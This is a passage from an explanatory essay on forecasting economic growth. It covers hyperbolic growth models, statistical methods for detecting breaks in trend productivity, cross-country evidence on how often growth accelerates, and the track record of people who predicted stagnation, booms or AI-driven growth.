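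Roodman checked whether such errors mattered by scaling the older figures down and then up by their margins of error. The median date of the explosion moved only between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that an error affecting all the early figures in the same direction would change the result little, but it is weaker evidence about errors that differ from one date to the next, which could create or hide an acceleration.

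The choice of data made more difference. Roodman preferred to start the series in 10,000 BCE, partly because language had changed how ideas spread long before then. Fitting the model to figures going back a million years gives humanity a 98% chance of never taking off. Fitting it to income per person instead of total output puts the typical growth explosion before 6600 BCE. Roodman gave sensible reasons for preferring total output since 10,000 BCE, but that version also produces the simulated histories most like the real one.

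Ben Garfinkel doubted that history shows smooth acceleration. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) found that one model of this kind may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if a key parameter is estimated from more recent data. Roodman replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to output (B = 1), whereas any B above zero eventually leads to an explosion. But Roodman agreed that growth may accelerate in episodes, and he acknowledged that, with data this bad, elaborate mathematics might not give more insight than an informal argument.

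Hanson and Roodman both knew that industrialization had happened when they chose their equations, so a good fit to the past is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. Better data would not remove this problem. Roodman kept the data after 1700 out of his estimates, but knowing what happened later could still influence his choice of model. Someone in 1700 would have had little reason to prefer an equation in which growth explodes to one in which it stays slow. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, asked him to announce future tests before seeing the data.

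In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of world population data. The curve fit the data well and reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, though they probably chose the exact day as a joke. It implied that the population growth rate would keep rising, but the rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

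## Why do growth forecasts follow breaks instead of anticipating them?

Forecasters estimate trend growth mainly from past growth, so a break can't affect their estimates until it has begun. Even then, normal year-to-year variation can hide it. In a typical year, American productivity growth differs from its average by about 1.5 percentage points, roughly the size of the shifts of the 1970s and 1990s.

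Some delay is therefore unavoidable. It is less obvious how much delay the noise can justify, and whether forecasters have been slower than that.

### An updating rule

Edge and colleagues used a two-line model of productivity growth:

growth = trend + noise

trend = last year's trend + a small random change

Forecasters see growth but never the trend. If the noise and the changes in trend both follow a normal distribution, the best way to estimate the trend is the Kalman filter, a method from around 1960 that engineers use to track moving objects from imprecise measurements. For this model the filter settles down to a simple rule:

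new trend = old trend + λ × (actual growth − old trend).

The updating weight λ is the share of each year's surprise that the forecaster adds to the trend, and Edge and colleagues set it at 0.115. If the estimated trend is 2% and growth turns out to be 4%, the new estimate is 2 + 0.115 × 2 = 2.23%.

The right weight depends on φ, the variance of the yearly changes in trend divided by the variance of the noise:

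λ = (φ / 2) × (√(1 + 4/φ) − 1).

If the trend hardly ever moved, φ and λ would both be close to zero, and forecasters should give almost no weight to a surprising year. If the trend moved much more than the noise, λ would be close to one, and they should treat each year's growth as the new trend. A λ of 0.115 corresponds to a φ of about 0.015, which means that with noise of 1.5 points, the trend typically moves by less than 0.2 points a year.

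Nobody knows the weight precisely. Edge and colleagues based theirs on an estimate by James Stock and Mark Watson that used GDP data to 1995. They also tried 0.08 and another economist's estimate of 0.22. In an earlier study by Laubach and Williams, the 90% confidence interval for the weight included zero, so even data through the late 1990s did not firmly rule out a trend that never changes.

After a lasting shift, the rule closes 11.5% of the remaining gap each year, so 0.885ⁿ of the original gap is left after n years. Closing half the gap takes 5.7 years. The table ignores noise.

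| Years after the shift | Share of the gap closed | Estimated trend after a fall from 3% to 1.5% | Estimated trend after a jump from 2% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 31% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 46% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 71% | 1.9% | 7.6% |

### How closely forecasters match the rule

Edge and colleagues applied the rule to the productivity figures available each January and compared the results with published long-run forecasts. The table gives the change since 1995, in percentage points.

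| | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating rule | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| SPF | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| CEA | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| CBO | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The rule matches the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) best, including its dips in 1997 and 2002, though a weight of about 0.10 would have fitted slightly better. The fit for the 1970s is looser. By 1980 the rule's estimate of the trend had fallen by 1.2 points and that of the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) by 1.3, but most of the rule's drop came in January 1975, during the recession, while almost half of the council's came in 1979.

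The rule uses only past productivity growth. Forecasters in the late 1990s could also read about the internet, computer prices and company profits, yet their long-run forecasts were close to what a mechanical extrapolation would have produced. They may not have used this rule or anything like it, since most weighted averages of recent growth would follow a similar path.

It is also hard to call forecasters irrational for being slow. The published estimates of λ come from revised data, and Edge and colleagues note that the best weight for unrevised data is probably lower, because early figures contain more error. A higher weight would have produced some embarrassing forecasts. With a weight of 0.22, the estimated trend falls from 2.8% in January 1974 to 1.3% a year later, then rises to 1.9% by 1977. In January 1997, just over a year into the boom, it is 0.8%.

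Households and firms also seem to have been slow to learn about changes in trend growth. Edge and colleagues simulated an economy in which everyone recognises a rise in trend growth at once. Interest rates jumped, and investment and employment fell sharply, which is the opposite of what happened in the late 1990s. When people in the simulation learned about the trend through the updating rule instead, employment and investment went through a long boom and interest rates rose only gradually. This evidence is indirect because it depends on the rest of the simulated economy being realistic.

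### Large jumps

The rule works badly for a break much larger than any in the American record. If growth jumped from 2% to 10% and stayed there, the rule would give a trend of about 4.5% after three years, and its forecasts for those years would have been too low by 8.0, 7.1 and 6.3 points. An equally weighted average of the past 25 years would have risen only to about 3%.

Yet the first year alone would be more than five standard deviations above the old trend. If the noise is normally distributed, a year that good would occur by chance less than once in ten million years.

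A single year's growth figure is much stronger evidence of a large shift in trend than of a small one. Suppose the trend has either stayed where it was or moved to one particular higher rate, and growth comes in exactly at the higher rate. That figure multiplies the odds of a shift by about 1.6 if the higher rate is 1.5 points above the old one, and by about 1.5 million if it is 8 points above. A forecaster who had put the odds of an 8-point jump at one in a thousand would be almost certain by the end of the year that the figure was not ordinary noise. A serious statistical error or a rebound from a pandemic could also produce one such year, so it might take a second year to establish that the change was lasting.

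The updating rule misses all this because it adds the same 11.5% of every surprise to the trend. This is right only if the trend moves in small, normally distributed steps. With the weight that Edge and colleagues chose, even a 1.5-point shift in a single year is about eight times the typical step, and an 8-point jump is more than forty times. In *Estimating changes in trend growth of total factor productivity*, French (2001) found that large changes in trend TFP growth were much more common than a normal distribution allows, with big outliers in 1973. Once French allowed for these large changes, the estimated trend changed only rarely. Edge and colleagues offered their model only as a convenient approximation.

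### Models that return to the old average

Many forecasting models assume that the economy will return to an average or long-run relationship. David Hendry and Michael Clements have argued since the 1990s that this assumption is the main reason forecasts fail after a break. They call a change in the average a location shift.

A simple model of this kind is

forecast = old average + ρ × (latest growth − old average),

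where ρ, between zero and one, measures how long a departure from the average persists. Take British productivity, which grew by 2.1% a year before the financial crisis and 0.6% in the 2010s, and let ρ be 0.5, a made-up value. With growth at 0.6%, the model's forecast is about 1.4% for next year, 1.7% for the year after and almost 2.1% for the fifth year. A year later, with growth still at 0.6%, it produces the same upward path again. In Hendry (2005), forecasts after such a shift tend to move in the opposite direction to the data. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) published forecasts with roughly this shape for more than a decade.

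Castle and colleagues show in their 2016 overview that even an economist who knew the exact equations governing the economy before the break would make errors in one direction afterwards, until someone updated the average in those equations. If instead every other number changed and the average stayed the same, the forecasts would become less precise but would still be right on average. Adding variables or refining the equations therefore does little to protect a forecaster against a location shift.

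They review several partial remedies:

- Intercept correction adds recent forecast errors to the next forecast. Forecasters already do this widely, and many of the best-known failures happened anyway.
- Differencing replaces the old average with the latest figures, so that the model has nothing to return to.
- Exponential smoothing moves the forecast part of the way towards each new figure, as the updating rule does.
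- Pooling averages the forecasts of several models, which helps if a break affects them differently.

Castle and colleagues compare these remedies to insurance, because they make forecasts less accurate in quiet times. The crudest remedy is to forecast that next year's growth will equal this year's. With noise of 1.5 points and no break, this gives a typical error of 2.1 points, because the error contains two years' noise, while forecasting the long-run average gives 1.5. If the average has shifted by 1.5 points, the size of the breaks in the 1970s and 1990s, forecasting the old average also gives a typical error of 2.1, so the crude remedy is no better even after the break. After an 8-point jump, though, forecasting the old average gives an error of 8.1 points, while repeating the latest figure still gives 2.1.

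Martinez, Castle and Hendry (2022), in *Smooth robust multi-horizon forecasts*, reduce the extra error from relying on the latest figure by averaging several recent ones. In the example above, a two-year average would cut the typical error from 2.1 points to 1.8. In evidence to a parliamentary committee, *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026) tested such a method on British productivity from 2010, using the data available at the time. Before the pandemic, its forecasts were substantially more accurate than the OBR's when looking more than about five quarters ahead. With data to 2025, the two were about equally accurate up to roughly ten quarters ahead, and the OBR's forecasts were increasingly worse after that.

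The comparison somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it starts just after a break that turned out to last, when giving up quickly on the old trend was bound to improve forecasts. If British productivity had rebounded, the smoothed forecasts would have looked too pessimistic and the OBR would have seemed right to wait.

In *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors?* (2026), the same three economists also argue that the OBR needs to overhaul its forecasting model, which the Treasury built in the 1970s. The model's age is probably not the main problem, because OBR staff adjust its output by judgement and chose to assume that productivity growth would recover. A newer model with the same assumption would have produced much the same error.

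### Methods that look for a change of regime

Forecasters can shorten the delay by using other series that share productivity's trend but have different noise. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, a New York Fed article from November 2006, Kahn and Rich added inflation-adjusted hourly pay and consumer spending per hour worked to the productivity data. Over long periods, pay should rise with output per hour, and households should spend more when they expect a rise in income to last. An earlier paper on the model, *Tracking the new economy*, had found that productivity figures alone gave too little evidence of a change.

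Kahn and Rich use a regime-switching model, the type that the San Francisco Fed uses, with two trend growth rates, 2.9% and 1.3%. It can move from one rate to the other much faster than the updating rule can. They also tried adding share prices, which might move as soon as investors foresee faster growth, but share prices were so volatile that they made the estimates worse, even with hindsight.

Kahn and Rich's model showed little sign of the acceleration on the data available in August 1997. The probability of high growth rose clearly on the August 1998 data, and by August 1999 it was almost the same as the estimate made with hindsight. Kahn and Rich counted this as detection within two years because their model dates the change to 1997, but detection took nearly four years if the change is dated to late 1995, as is more usual. Most forecasters made their big revision in early 2000, only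 about six months after the model had detected the change. Kahn and Rich also designed the model after the event, when they knew that American growth had switched between two fairly distinct rates.

The San Francisco Fed similarly tested its own regime-switching model by cutting off the data at 1997. The probability of high growth was rising but far from conclusive, even though the test used revised figures, which were much clearer than the data economists had at the time.

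The model detected the slowdown of the 2000s less reliably. In mid-2005 weak growth in pay raised its estimated probability of low growth. Statisticians then revised pay upwards, the probability fell below 5%, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich described the episode as a brief "false alarm". Growth had in fact slowed. Kahn and Rich (2011), in *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed*, report that after data revisions in August 2007 the model gave a high probability of low growth going back to 2004. The probability fell again after 2009, when output per hour appeared to have grown by more than 6% in a year. It was down to about 40% by mid-2011, but further revisions that August raised it to 90%.

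The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), an update of the same model, says the model detected both changes within about two years. The update uses only each August's data, so it omits the reversal of November 2006, but it does report several false signals, mostly around recessions.

### A model with 28 series

*Tracking the slowdown in long-run GDP growth* (Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella, 2017) uses a dynamic factor model. The model combines 28 series, including output, spending, jobs, house building and business surveys, and extracts the movement they have in common, which is mostly the business cycle. The surveys are especially useful because respondents report whether business is better or worse than usual, so the average response should not change when trend growth does. Removing the cycle makes it easier to see whether GDP is growing more slowly than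 the cycle can explain. The model also allows trend growth to drift a little each month.

They re-estimated the model for every day from 2000 to mid-2015 on which new data appeared, using only the data available at the time. By the summer of 2010, the model showed a significant fall in trend growth. A revision to the national accounts that July triggered this result by lowering estimated consumption growth in the first year of the recovery from 2.5% to 1.6%. The revision also changed the model's estimates of past trend growth, which now placed most of the slowdown before the financial crisis.

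A standard test for sudden breaks, run on the same GDP data for comparison, put the most likely date of the break in spring 2000. The result was not statistically significant until mid-2012, even at the lenient 10% level.

| Break | Method | Start of the break | When the evidence became clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s acceleration | SPF and CEA forecasts | Late 1995 | Early 2000 |
| 1990s acceleration | Kahn and Rich | 1997 | August 1999 |
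| 2000s productivity slowdown | Kahn and Rich | 2004 | August 2007, and again in August 2011 |
| 2000s GDP slowdown | Antolin-Diaz and colleagues | Gradual, from about 2000 | Summer 2010 |
| 2000s GDP slowdown | Standard break test | Spring 2000 | Mid-2012 |

These dates depend on modelling details. An earlier version of the factor model, described in VoxEU's *Tracking GDP when long-run growth is uncertain*, detected the slowdown in summer 2011, a year later than the published version. Leaving consumption out of the published version also delays detection by a year.

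The model's advantage over professional forecasters also came late. From 2003 to about 2010, its estimate of long-run growth was very close to that of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The two then diverged, and by mid-2015 the survey's estimate was still 2.5%, compared with about 2% in the model. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues found that ignoring the change in trend would have made short-term GDP forecasts about one percentage point too high on average from 2009 to 2015.

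The quicker methods would still be unsuitable for an economy that suddenly grew by 10% a year. Kahn and Rich's model allows only two trend growth rates, so even if it put the probability of high growth near 100%, its estimate of the trend would be only about 3%. The 2025 update estimates those rates from data up to 2019 because the pandemic's swings were too extreme to include, and an economist might at first treat a real jump as another outlier. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues start by assuming that trend growth typically changes by about 0.4 percentage points in ten years. Their model also allows the size of temporary swings to vary, so it would probably attribute much of a sudden jump to an unusually volatile year. Economists could modify either model to allow for large jumps, but they would have to consider such jumps possible before the data showed one.

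### Detection without foresight

A method that detects a break in two years instead of five is valuable to a central bank or finance ministry. But it still needs two years of data from after the break, so it would not have helped someone making a ten-year projection in 1972 or 1995.

The models contain no causes that could give advance warning. In the updating rule and the factor model, the trend is as likely to rise as to fall, so the best forecast of next year's trend is this year's. The factor model's margin of error widens for years further ahead, which allows for later breaks but doesn't indicate their timing or direction. A regime-switching model has a fixed chance of moving from one regime to the other. If low-growth periods last 25 years on average, the chance of leaving one is 4% a year, and it is the same in the second year of the period as in the year before growth picks up.

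They can also be inconclusive about the present. The Cleveland Fed's update put the latest probability of a high-growth regime at 41%, up sharply after a revision to the national accounts. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, output per hour grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is almost exactly halfway between the model's two current rates, 1.3% and 3.0%, so on its own it leaves the odds practically unchanged.

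### Incentives and herding

Forecasters may also be slow to change their forecasts because they want to protect their reputations. An economist who is wrong alone may lose more credibility than one who is wrong along with everyone else. An official body can look careless if it sharply revises its estimate of trend growth and then has to reverse the revision.

These motives are plausible, but they aren't needed to explain most of the delay. The updating rule includes no career concerns and was about as slow as the forecasters in the 1990s. However, forecasters who copied one another would produce much the same pattern, so the similarity doesn't rule out herding.

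Kuang and Mitra (2016), in *Long-run growth uncertainty*, compared the long-run forecasts of the CEA, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the SPF with a smoothed measure of actual trend growth since the early 1990s. The gap between forecast and trend was very persistent, with a year-to-year correlation of 0.93 to 0.96. The comparison is partly unfair to the forecasters, because the smoothed trend uses data from later years. Kuang and Mitra also found that long-run forecasts rise in booms and fall in slumps, even though a temporary swing should have little effect on growth over the next decade. The CEA's long-run growth forecast had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.76 with the state of the economy, depending on how they measured the cycle. Kuang and Mitra's explanation is that forecasters extrapolate from recent growth, and it gives no role to reputation.

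Incentives are a more plausible explanation when forecasters adjusted more slowly than the data allowed. The Survey of Professional Forecasters was slower to adjust than the factor model after 2010, and the Office for Budget Responsibility made a long series of cuts to its productivity forecast. In both cases, forecasters may have been protecting their reputations, or they may have sincerely believed that growth would return to normal. We can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

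## How often does growth break, and have those who predicted breaks done better?

Any method of forecasting growth needs an assumption about how often the trend changes. The United States has had about three breaks in productivity growth since the Second World War, in 1973, the mid-1990s and around 2004. That is roughly one every 25 years, or about a one in three chance in any decade, but three events are too few to estimate a frequency reliably. Economists have therefore studied the records of many countries.

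### Growth accelerations since the 1950s

Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, looked for large, sustained increases in growth in 110 countries. They counted an acceleration if growth in output per person rose by at least 2 percentage points and then averaged at least 3.5% a year over eight years. Output also had to pass its earlier peak, to exclude mere recoveries from slumps.

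"Growth Accelerations", a 2005 paper by Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, found 83 accelerations that began between 1957 and 1992, and 60 of the 110 countries it studied had at least one. An acceleration could have begun in 3,097 country-years, so a country had about a 2.7% chance of starting one in a given year, or roughly one in four over a decade. Growth rose by an average of 4.7 percentage points, and most of the accelerations were far larger than any break in the American record.

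Many growth accelerations did not last. Hausmann and colleagues could follow 69 of them for about another decade. The economy kept growing by at least 2% a year in 37 cases, grew more slowly in 16, and shrank in the other 16.

The count also depends on the definition and the data. There are 125 accelerations if growth has to stay high for five years, and 37 if it has to stay high for ten. The largest acceleration on the list is Haiti's in 1990, when growth apparently rose from −2.3% to 12.7% a year, but in the World Bank's data for the same period, Haiti's growth fell from −1.4% to −5.0%. Most of the episodes that could be compared appeared in both datasets, though.

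Hausmann and colleagues then tested whether the usual explanations could have predicted when growth would accelerate. They tried economic reform, changes of political regime and sharp improvements in the prices a country gets for its exports relative to what it pays for imports. Some had a statistically significant effect, but they were of little use for forecasting. Their model's estimated chance of an acceleration averaged about 10% around the accelerations that did happen, compared with about 7% across the whole sample.

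Political change is connected to growth accelerations but is a poor predictor of them. About half of all accelerations came during or soon after a change of regime. However, regimes change often, and only 14% of the changes came with or before an acceleration. The figure for economic liberalisation was 18%. A country picked at random, with a 2.7% chance of accelerating each year, would have had about a 17% chance of doing so within seven years, roughly the period that Hausmann and colleagues allowed.

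Xu (2011), in *Good Estimation or Good Luck?*, repeated the analysis and found that even the modest effects found earlier were sensitive to changes in the sample or the measures.

### Weak persistence from one decade to the next

If growth breaks this often, a country's recent growth should be a poor guide to its future growth. In *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (1993), Easterly, Kremer and colleagues found that the correlation between countries' growth rates in one decade and the next was only 0.1 to 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 means that past growth accounts for about 9% of the variation in later growth. The correlation was also low over longer periods, at about 0.12 between one thirty-year period and the next for 23 countries with data back to 1870.

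Economists often explain growth by features of a country such as its schooling or political stability, but these change slowly, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between decades, so they can't easily explain why growth changes so much. Easterly and colleagues suggested that luck, particularly changes in export and import prices, matters more than most economists had assumed. They also suggested that a country's characteristics may determine how rich it is relative to others, while worldwide technological change sets long-run growth for every country.

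Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, updated the calculation with data to 2010 and got correlations of 0.24 to 0.36 between adjacent decades. Between decades with a twenty-year gap, the correlation was close to zero. They used this to criticise forecasts that China and India would keep growing at exceptional rates. The simplest of their equations is

growth next decade = 2.3% + 0.205 × growth this decade.

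A country growing at 9% a year would then be expected to grow at about 4.1% in the next decade. The OECD had projected that output per person in China would grow by 6.6% a year from 2011 to 2030. By China's official figures, growth over the ten years after 2013 was between 5% and 6%, so it slowed, as Pritchett and Summers predicted, but by less than their equation would have predicted.

They also listed earlier mistakes that came from assuming recent growth would continue. Paul Samuelson wrote in his economics textbook that the Soviet Union had a good chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s, and until the end of that decade many people thought Japan would keep growing faster than its competitors.

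### Catch-up growth and the technological frontier

Most of this evidence comes from countries that were well behind the richest ones. A poor country can grow very quickly by adopting machines and methods already used elsewhere, and a war or a bad government can stop that growth just as quickly. A country at the technological frontier, where firms already use the best available methods, has to wait for someone to invent better ones.

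The difference in frequency between poor and rich countries is smaller than this might suggest. In Hausmann and colleagues' data, the chance of an acceleration was 3.4% a year in the poorest quarter of countries and 2.0% in the richest quarter. But 11 of the 17 accelerations in the OECD group began between 1957 and 1967, when several of these countries were still catching up with the United States. The United States had one acceleration, in 1961, when its growth rose from 0.9% to 3.9% a year.

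That break looks large because it compares eight weak years with eight strong ones. Over periods of about thirty years, American growth has changed much less, by no more than about one percentage point from one period to the next. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, put growth in US output per person at 1.4% a year from 1901 to 1930, 2.2% from 1931 to 1960, 2.5% from 1961 to 1990 and 1.5% from 1991 to 2017.

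So the one in four chance per decade shouldn't be applied to the United States today, because it would greatly overstate how often large accelerations have happened at the frontier. It also doesn't help estimate the chance of growth accelerating to 10% or 30% a year, because a country catching up with the frontier slows down once it gets there.

The frontier has had no lasting acceleration of, say, five percentage points in about 200 years of modern growth. This only loosely limits how common such breaks can be. Even if the chance were 1.5% a year, or about 14% over a decade, there would be about a 5% probability of seeing none in 200 years. This calculation assumes the chance is the same every year, which people who expect AI to accelerate growth would dispute.

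### How breaks widen long-run forecasts

Müller and colleagues allowed for breaks in their forecast by letting the trend drift. They used data on 113 countries from 1900 to 2017 and divided each country's output per person into a worldwide component, which follows the average of the rich countries, and the country's position relative to it. The worldwide component's growth rate moves slowly around a long-run average of about 1.9% a year, and countries drift towards or away from the worldwide level, often over centuries.

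The resulting forecasts are very wide, with about a two in three chance that US output per person will grow by between 0.6% and 2.7% a year over the next fifty years. Americans would end up about 35% richer at the lower rate and nearly four times as rich at the higher one. The 90% ranges for individual countries are typically about five percentage points wide.

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, combined a statistical method with a survey of experts. Their median estimate of growth in world output per person from 2010 to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They wanted the estimate to inform climate policy, since a richer world would probably emit more greenhouse gases. According to a university summary of the study, *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater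 emissions* (2018), there is a more than 35% chance that greenhouse gas concentrations will exceed those in the most severe standard scenario.

*The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) reports a third set of estimates, from a survey of ten economists about growth as far ahead as 2300. The economists included Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon, who disagree about how much computers and AI will raise productivity.

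| Forecast of output per person | Period | Range, % a year | Chance of falling in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, United States | 50 years | 0.6 to 2.7 | 67% |
| Müller and colleagues, world | 50 years | 1.0 to 3.0 | 67% |
| Christensen and colleagues, world | 2010–2100 | 1.0 to 3.2 | 67%, if the distribution is normal |
| Rennert and colleagues, expert survey | 2020–2300 | −0.6 to 4.4 | 98% |

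The width of the statistical ranges depends partly on what the modelers assume. In Müller and colleagues' model, it depends heavily on how much the worldwide trend drifts, and they found that more than a century of data provided little information about this. Their estimate of the drift was almost the same as their starting assumption. When they raised that assumption by half, the 67% range for world growth over a hundred years widened from 1.1–3.0% to 0.7–3.1%.

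They also checked the model by fitting it only to data up to 1977 and forecasting each country's position relative to the worldwide component. About half of the countries ended up in the lowest quarter of their predicted range, compared with the quarter or so expected from well-calibrated forecasts. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 were better calibrated.

### The chance of growth far outside the sample

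These forecasts almost rule out explosive growth, mostly because of how economists made them. Rennert and colleagues used simulations from Müller and colleagues' model, and a few of the simulated paths had growth above 5% a year until 2300, which would make the average person more than 800,000 times richer. Rennert and colleagues considered such paths implausible, so they limited growth to a range based partly on the fastest and slowest growth any country had ever had. For a fifty-year period, the upper limit was the 7.0% a year that Equatorial Guinea achieved from 1958 to 2008. The limits affected fewer than 1% of the simulated values at each end. They were a sensible way to stop a few extreme paths from dominating an estimate of climate damage, but a forecast that excludes growth above a limit can't be used as evidence against such growth.

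The expert survey has a similar problem. Davidson noted that respondents couldn't comment on outcomes they considered less than 10% likely, so any probability given to those outcomes comes from the curve fitted to their answers. The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015) reports preliminary results from eleven experts, which show how much the fitting matters. One expert's fitted curve has a mean of 2.34% a year and a standard deviation of only 0.17 points, while another's has a mean of 0.60% and a standard deviation of 2.16.

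The project averaged the experts' answers into a single normal curve with a mean of 2.29% and a standard deviation of 1.15 percentage points, which gives about a 1% chance that growth will average more than 5% a year. Using the same answers to calculate the chance separately for each expert, and then averaging, gives almost 5%. About half of that comes from one unusually optimistic expert, whose answer may have changed, since Davidson's account of the finished survey includes nobody so optimistic. For average growth above 10%, the single curve gives a chance of about one in 100 billion, and the average of the separate curves gives about one in 100,000.

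A ninety-year average can also hide a short burst of explosive growth. If the world economy grew by 30% a year for ten years and then by 2% a year for eighty, its average growth would be about 4.8% a year. Someone who sees a 3% chance of average growth that high may therefore consider such a burst more likely than the figure suggests.

Newer surveys cover AI directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 people with strong forecasting records between October 2025 and February 2026. Experts expected American growth to rise to around 4% a year by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, with systems surpassing people at many mental and physical tasks. That would be a large break by American standards, though far from explosive growth.

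### Predictions of stagnation

People who predicted a break have a mixed record at best. One of the best known, the Harvard economist Alvin Hansen, warned the American Economic Association in December 1938 of what he called secular stagnation. Population growth was slowing, the United States had no new territory left to settle, and no new industry seemed likely to need as much investment as railways or cars had. Hansen concluded that businesses would invest too little to keep everyone employed unless the government made up the difference.

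The US population grew by about 7% in the 1930s, 14% in the 1940s and 18% in the 1950s. Hansen had assumed that birth rates would stay low after a decade of low ones, and did not expect the baby boom. Output per person also grew faster from 1931 to 1960 than in the previous thirty years, though Hansen's defenders can say that war and then a much larger government supplied the missing spending, as he had recommended. Larry Summers revived the idea of secular stagnation after the 2008 crisis, when low interest rates and weak growth made it look plausible again.

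Predictions of a post-war slump were easier to test because forecasters said when it would come. In August 1945 the federal office in charge of returning the economy to peacetime warned that eight million Americans could be unemployed by the following spring. Fewer than three million were. Output did fall sharply as military spending ended, but households had saved heavily during the war and wanted houses, cars and other goods they had been unable to buy. Forecasters wrongly predicted a break because they relied on pre-war spending habits and missed a change in how much people would spend.

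*The Limits to Growth*, which Donella Meadows and three colleagues published in 1972, is harder to score. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, describes it as an early computer modelling effort that produced scenarios of overshoot and falling living standards. In the book's standard scenario, industrial output per person keeps rising into the early twenty-first century and then collapses as resources run short. Meadows and colleagues said that if existing trends continued, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, so their forecast could still come true as late as 2072.

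*The Limits to Growth* calculated that known reserves of oil and several metals would run out before 2000. Critics often call this a prediction, but Meadows and colleagues expected more discoveries. Defenders have found that the book's standard scenario matched the data fairly well for the first thirty years. That is weak support, because growth continues in the scenario during those years, so simply extending the trend would have matched too. The later collapse distinguishes the book from an ordinary forecast, and there has been no sign of it so far.

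### Automation and the new economy

In the early 1960s many Americans worried that machines would soon produce almost everything and leave most people without work. In 1964 a group of academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, which argued that computers combined with automatic machinery would break the link between jobs and income. Unemployment fell from above 5% that year to below 4% by 1966, and it stayed there until the end of the decade. Nordhaus later showed that productivity growth was already slowing.

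In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but he expected only a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated" rise in productivity. The first forecast was badly wrong about timing, while the second was right, or even slightly too optimistic. Nordhaus points out that the two don't fit together well. If computers could do everything people can, productivity would probably accelerate a great deal. Simon's economic forecast may therefore have been right only because his technological one was wrong, which makes it poor evidence about what would happen if machines could do all human work.

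Like Greenspan, the "new economy" enthusiasts of the late 1990s were right that something had changed. In July 1997, when the official figures showed hardly any acceleration, Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden forecast in *Wired* 25 years of global prosperity, driven largely by new technology. But the boom lasted less than a decade, and output per person grew more slowly from 1991 to 2017 than in the previous thirty years. Someone who followed the enthusiasts would have done better than the official forecasts in the late 1990s but much worse after 2004.

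Timing and duration are therefore part of the prediction. If a forecaster correctly predicts that growth will rise but expects it to stay high for 25 years, and it stays high for only eight, the forecaster has predicted the first break but missed the second.

### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

Brynjolfsson and Gordon have made opposing predictions about productivity that others can check. Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, bet Gordon that output per hour in private US businesses outside farming would grow by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029.

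Gordon has argued for years that digital technology affects fewer parts of life than electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine did, and that growth will therefore probably stay slow. Brynjolfsson thinks the gains from a major technology arrive late because firms first spend time and money on retraining and reorganising, which produces little measured output.

Brynjolfsson is slightly ahead. Productivity grew by roughly 2% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2025, and by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If the average so far is 2%, he would win with growth of about 1.4% a year for the rest of the decade. Data revisions could still change this, since some past revisions were larger than his lead.

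The bet can't show by itself whether the trend has broken, though the winner can fairly claim to have judged the decade better. Suppose trend growth is still 1.5% a year, about what it was in the decade before the pandemic, and each year differs from it at random by 1.5 points. Average growth over the period of the bet would still exceed 1.8% about one time in four. The threshold is also far too low to test for an explosion, because Brynjolfsson would win whether growth was 1.9% or 19%.

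### Missing breaks and announcing false ones

Nobody kept a list of every predicted break, so nobody can calculate how often such predictions fail. The famous predictions are probably not typical, because people remember spectacular mistakes. Nordhaus's 1972 projection of slow growth was modest and mostly correct, but it is much less well known than *The Limits to Growth*, published the same year.

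Predicting breaks doesn't automatically improve on ignoring them. A forecaster who always expects the old trend to continue will miss every break, but one who announces a break every year will usually be wrong. If American growth has a one in three chance of breaking in a given decade, and accelerations and slowdowns are equally likely, someone who always predicts an acceleration will be right in about one decade in six by chance, so a single correct call is weak evidence of skill.

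Official forecasters missed the breaks of 1973, 1995 and 2004. If they forecast a steady trend whether or not a break is coming, their forecast is no evidence for or against a break now. Their poor record is a good reason to widen the range of possible outcomes in both directions, but it does not make an AI-driven acceleration more likely than a new slowdown. Anyone who predicts an acceleration needs separate evidence about what AI is doing to the economy.

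## What do the tests for an economic singularity measure, and what have they found?

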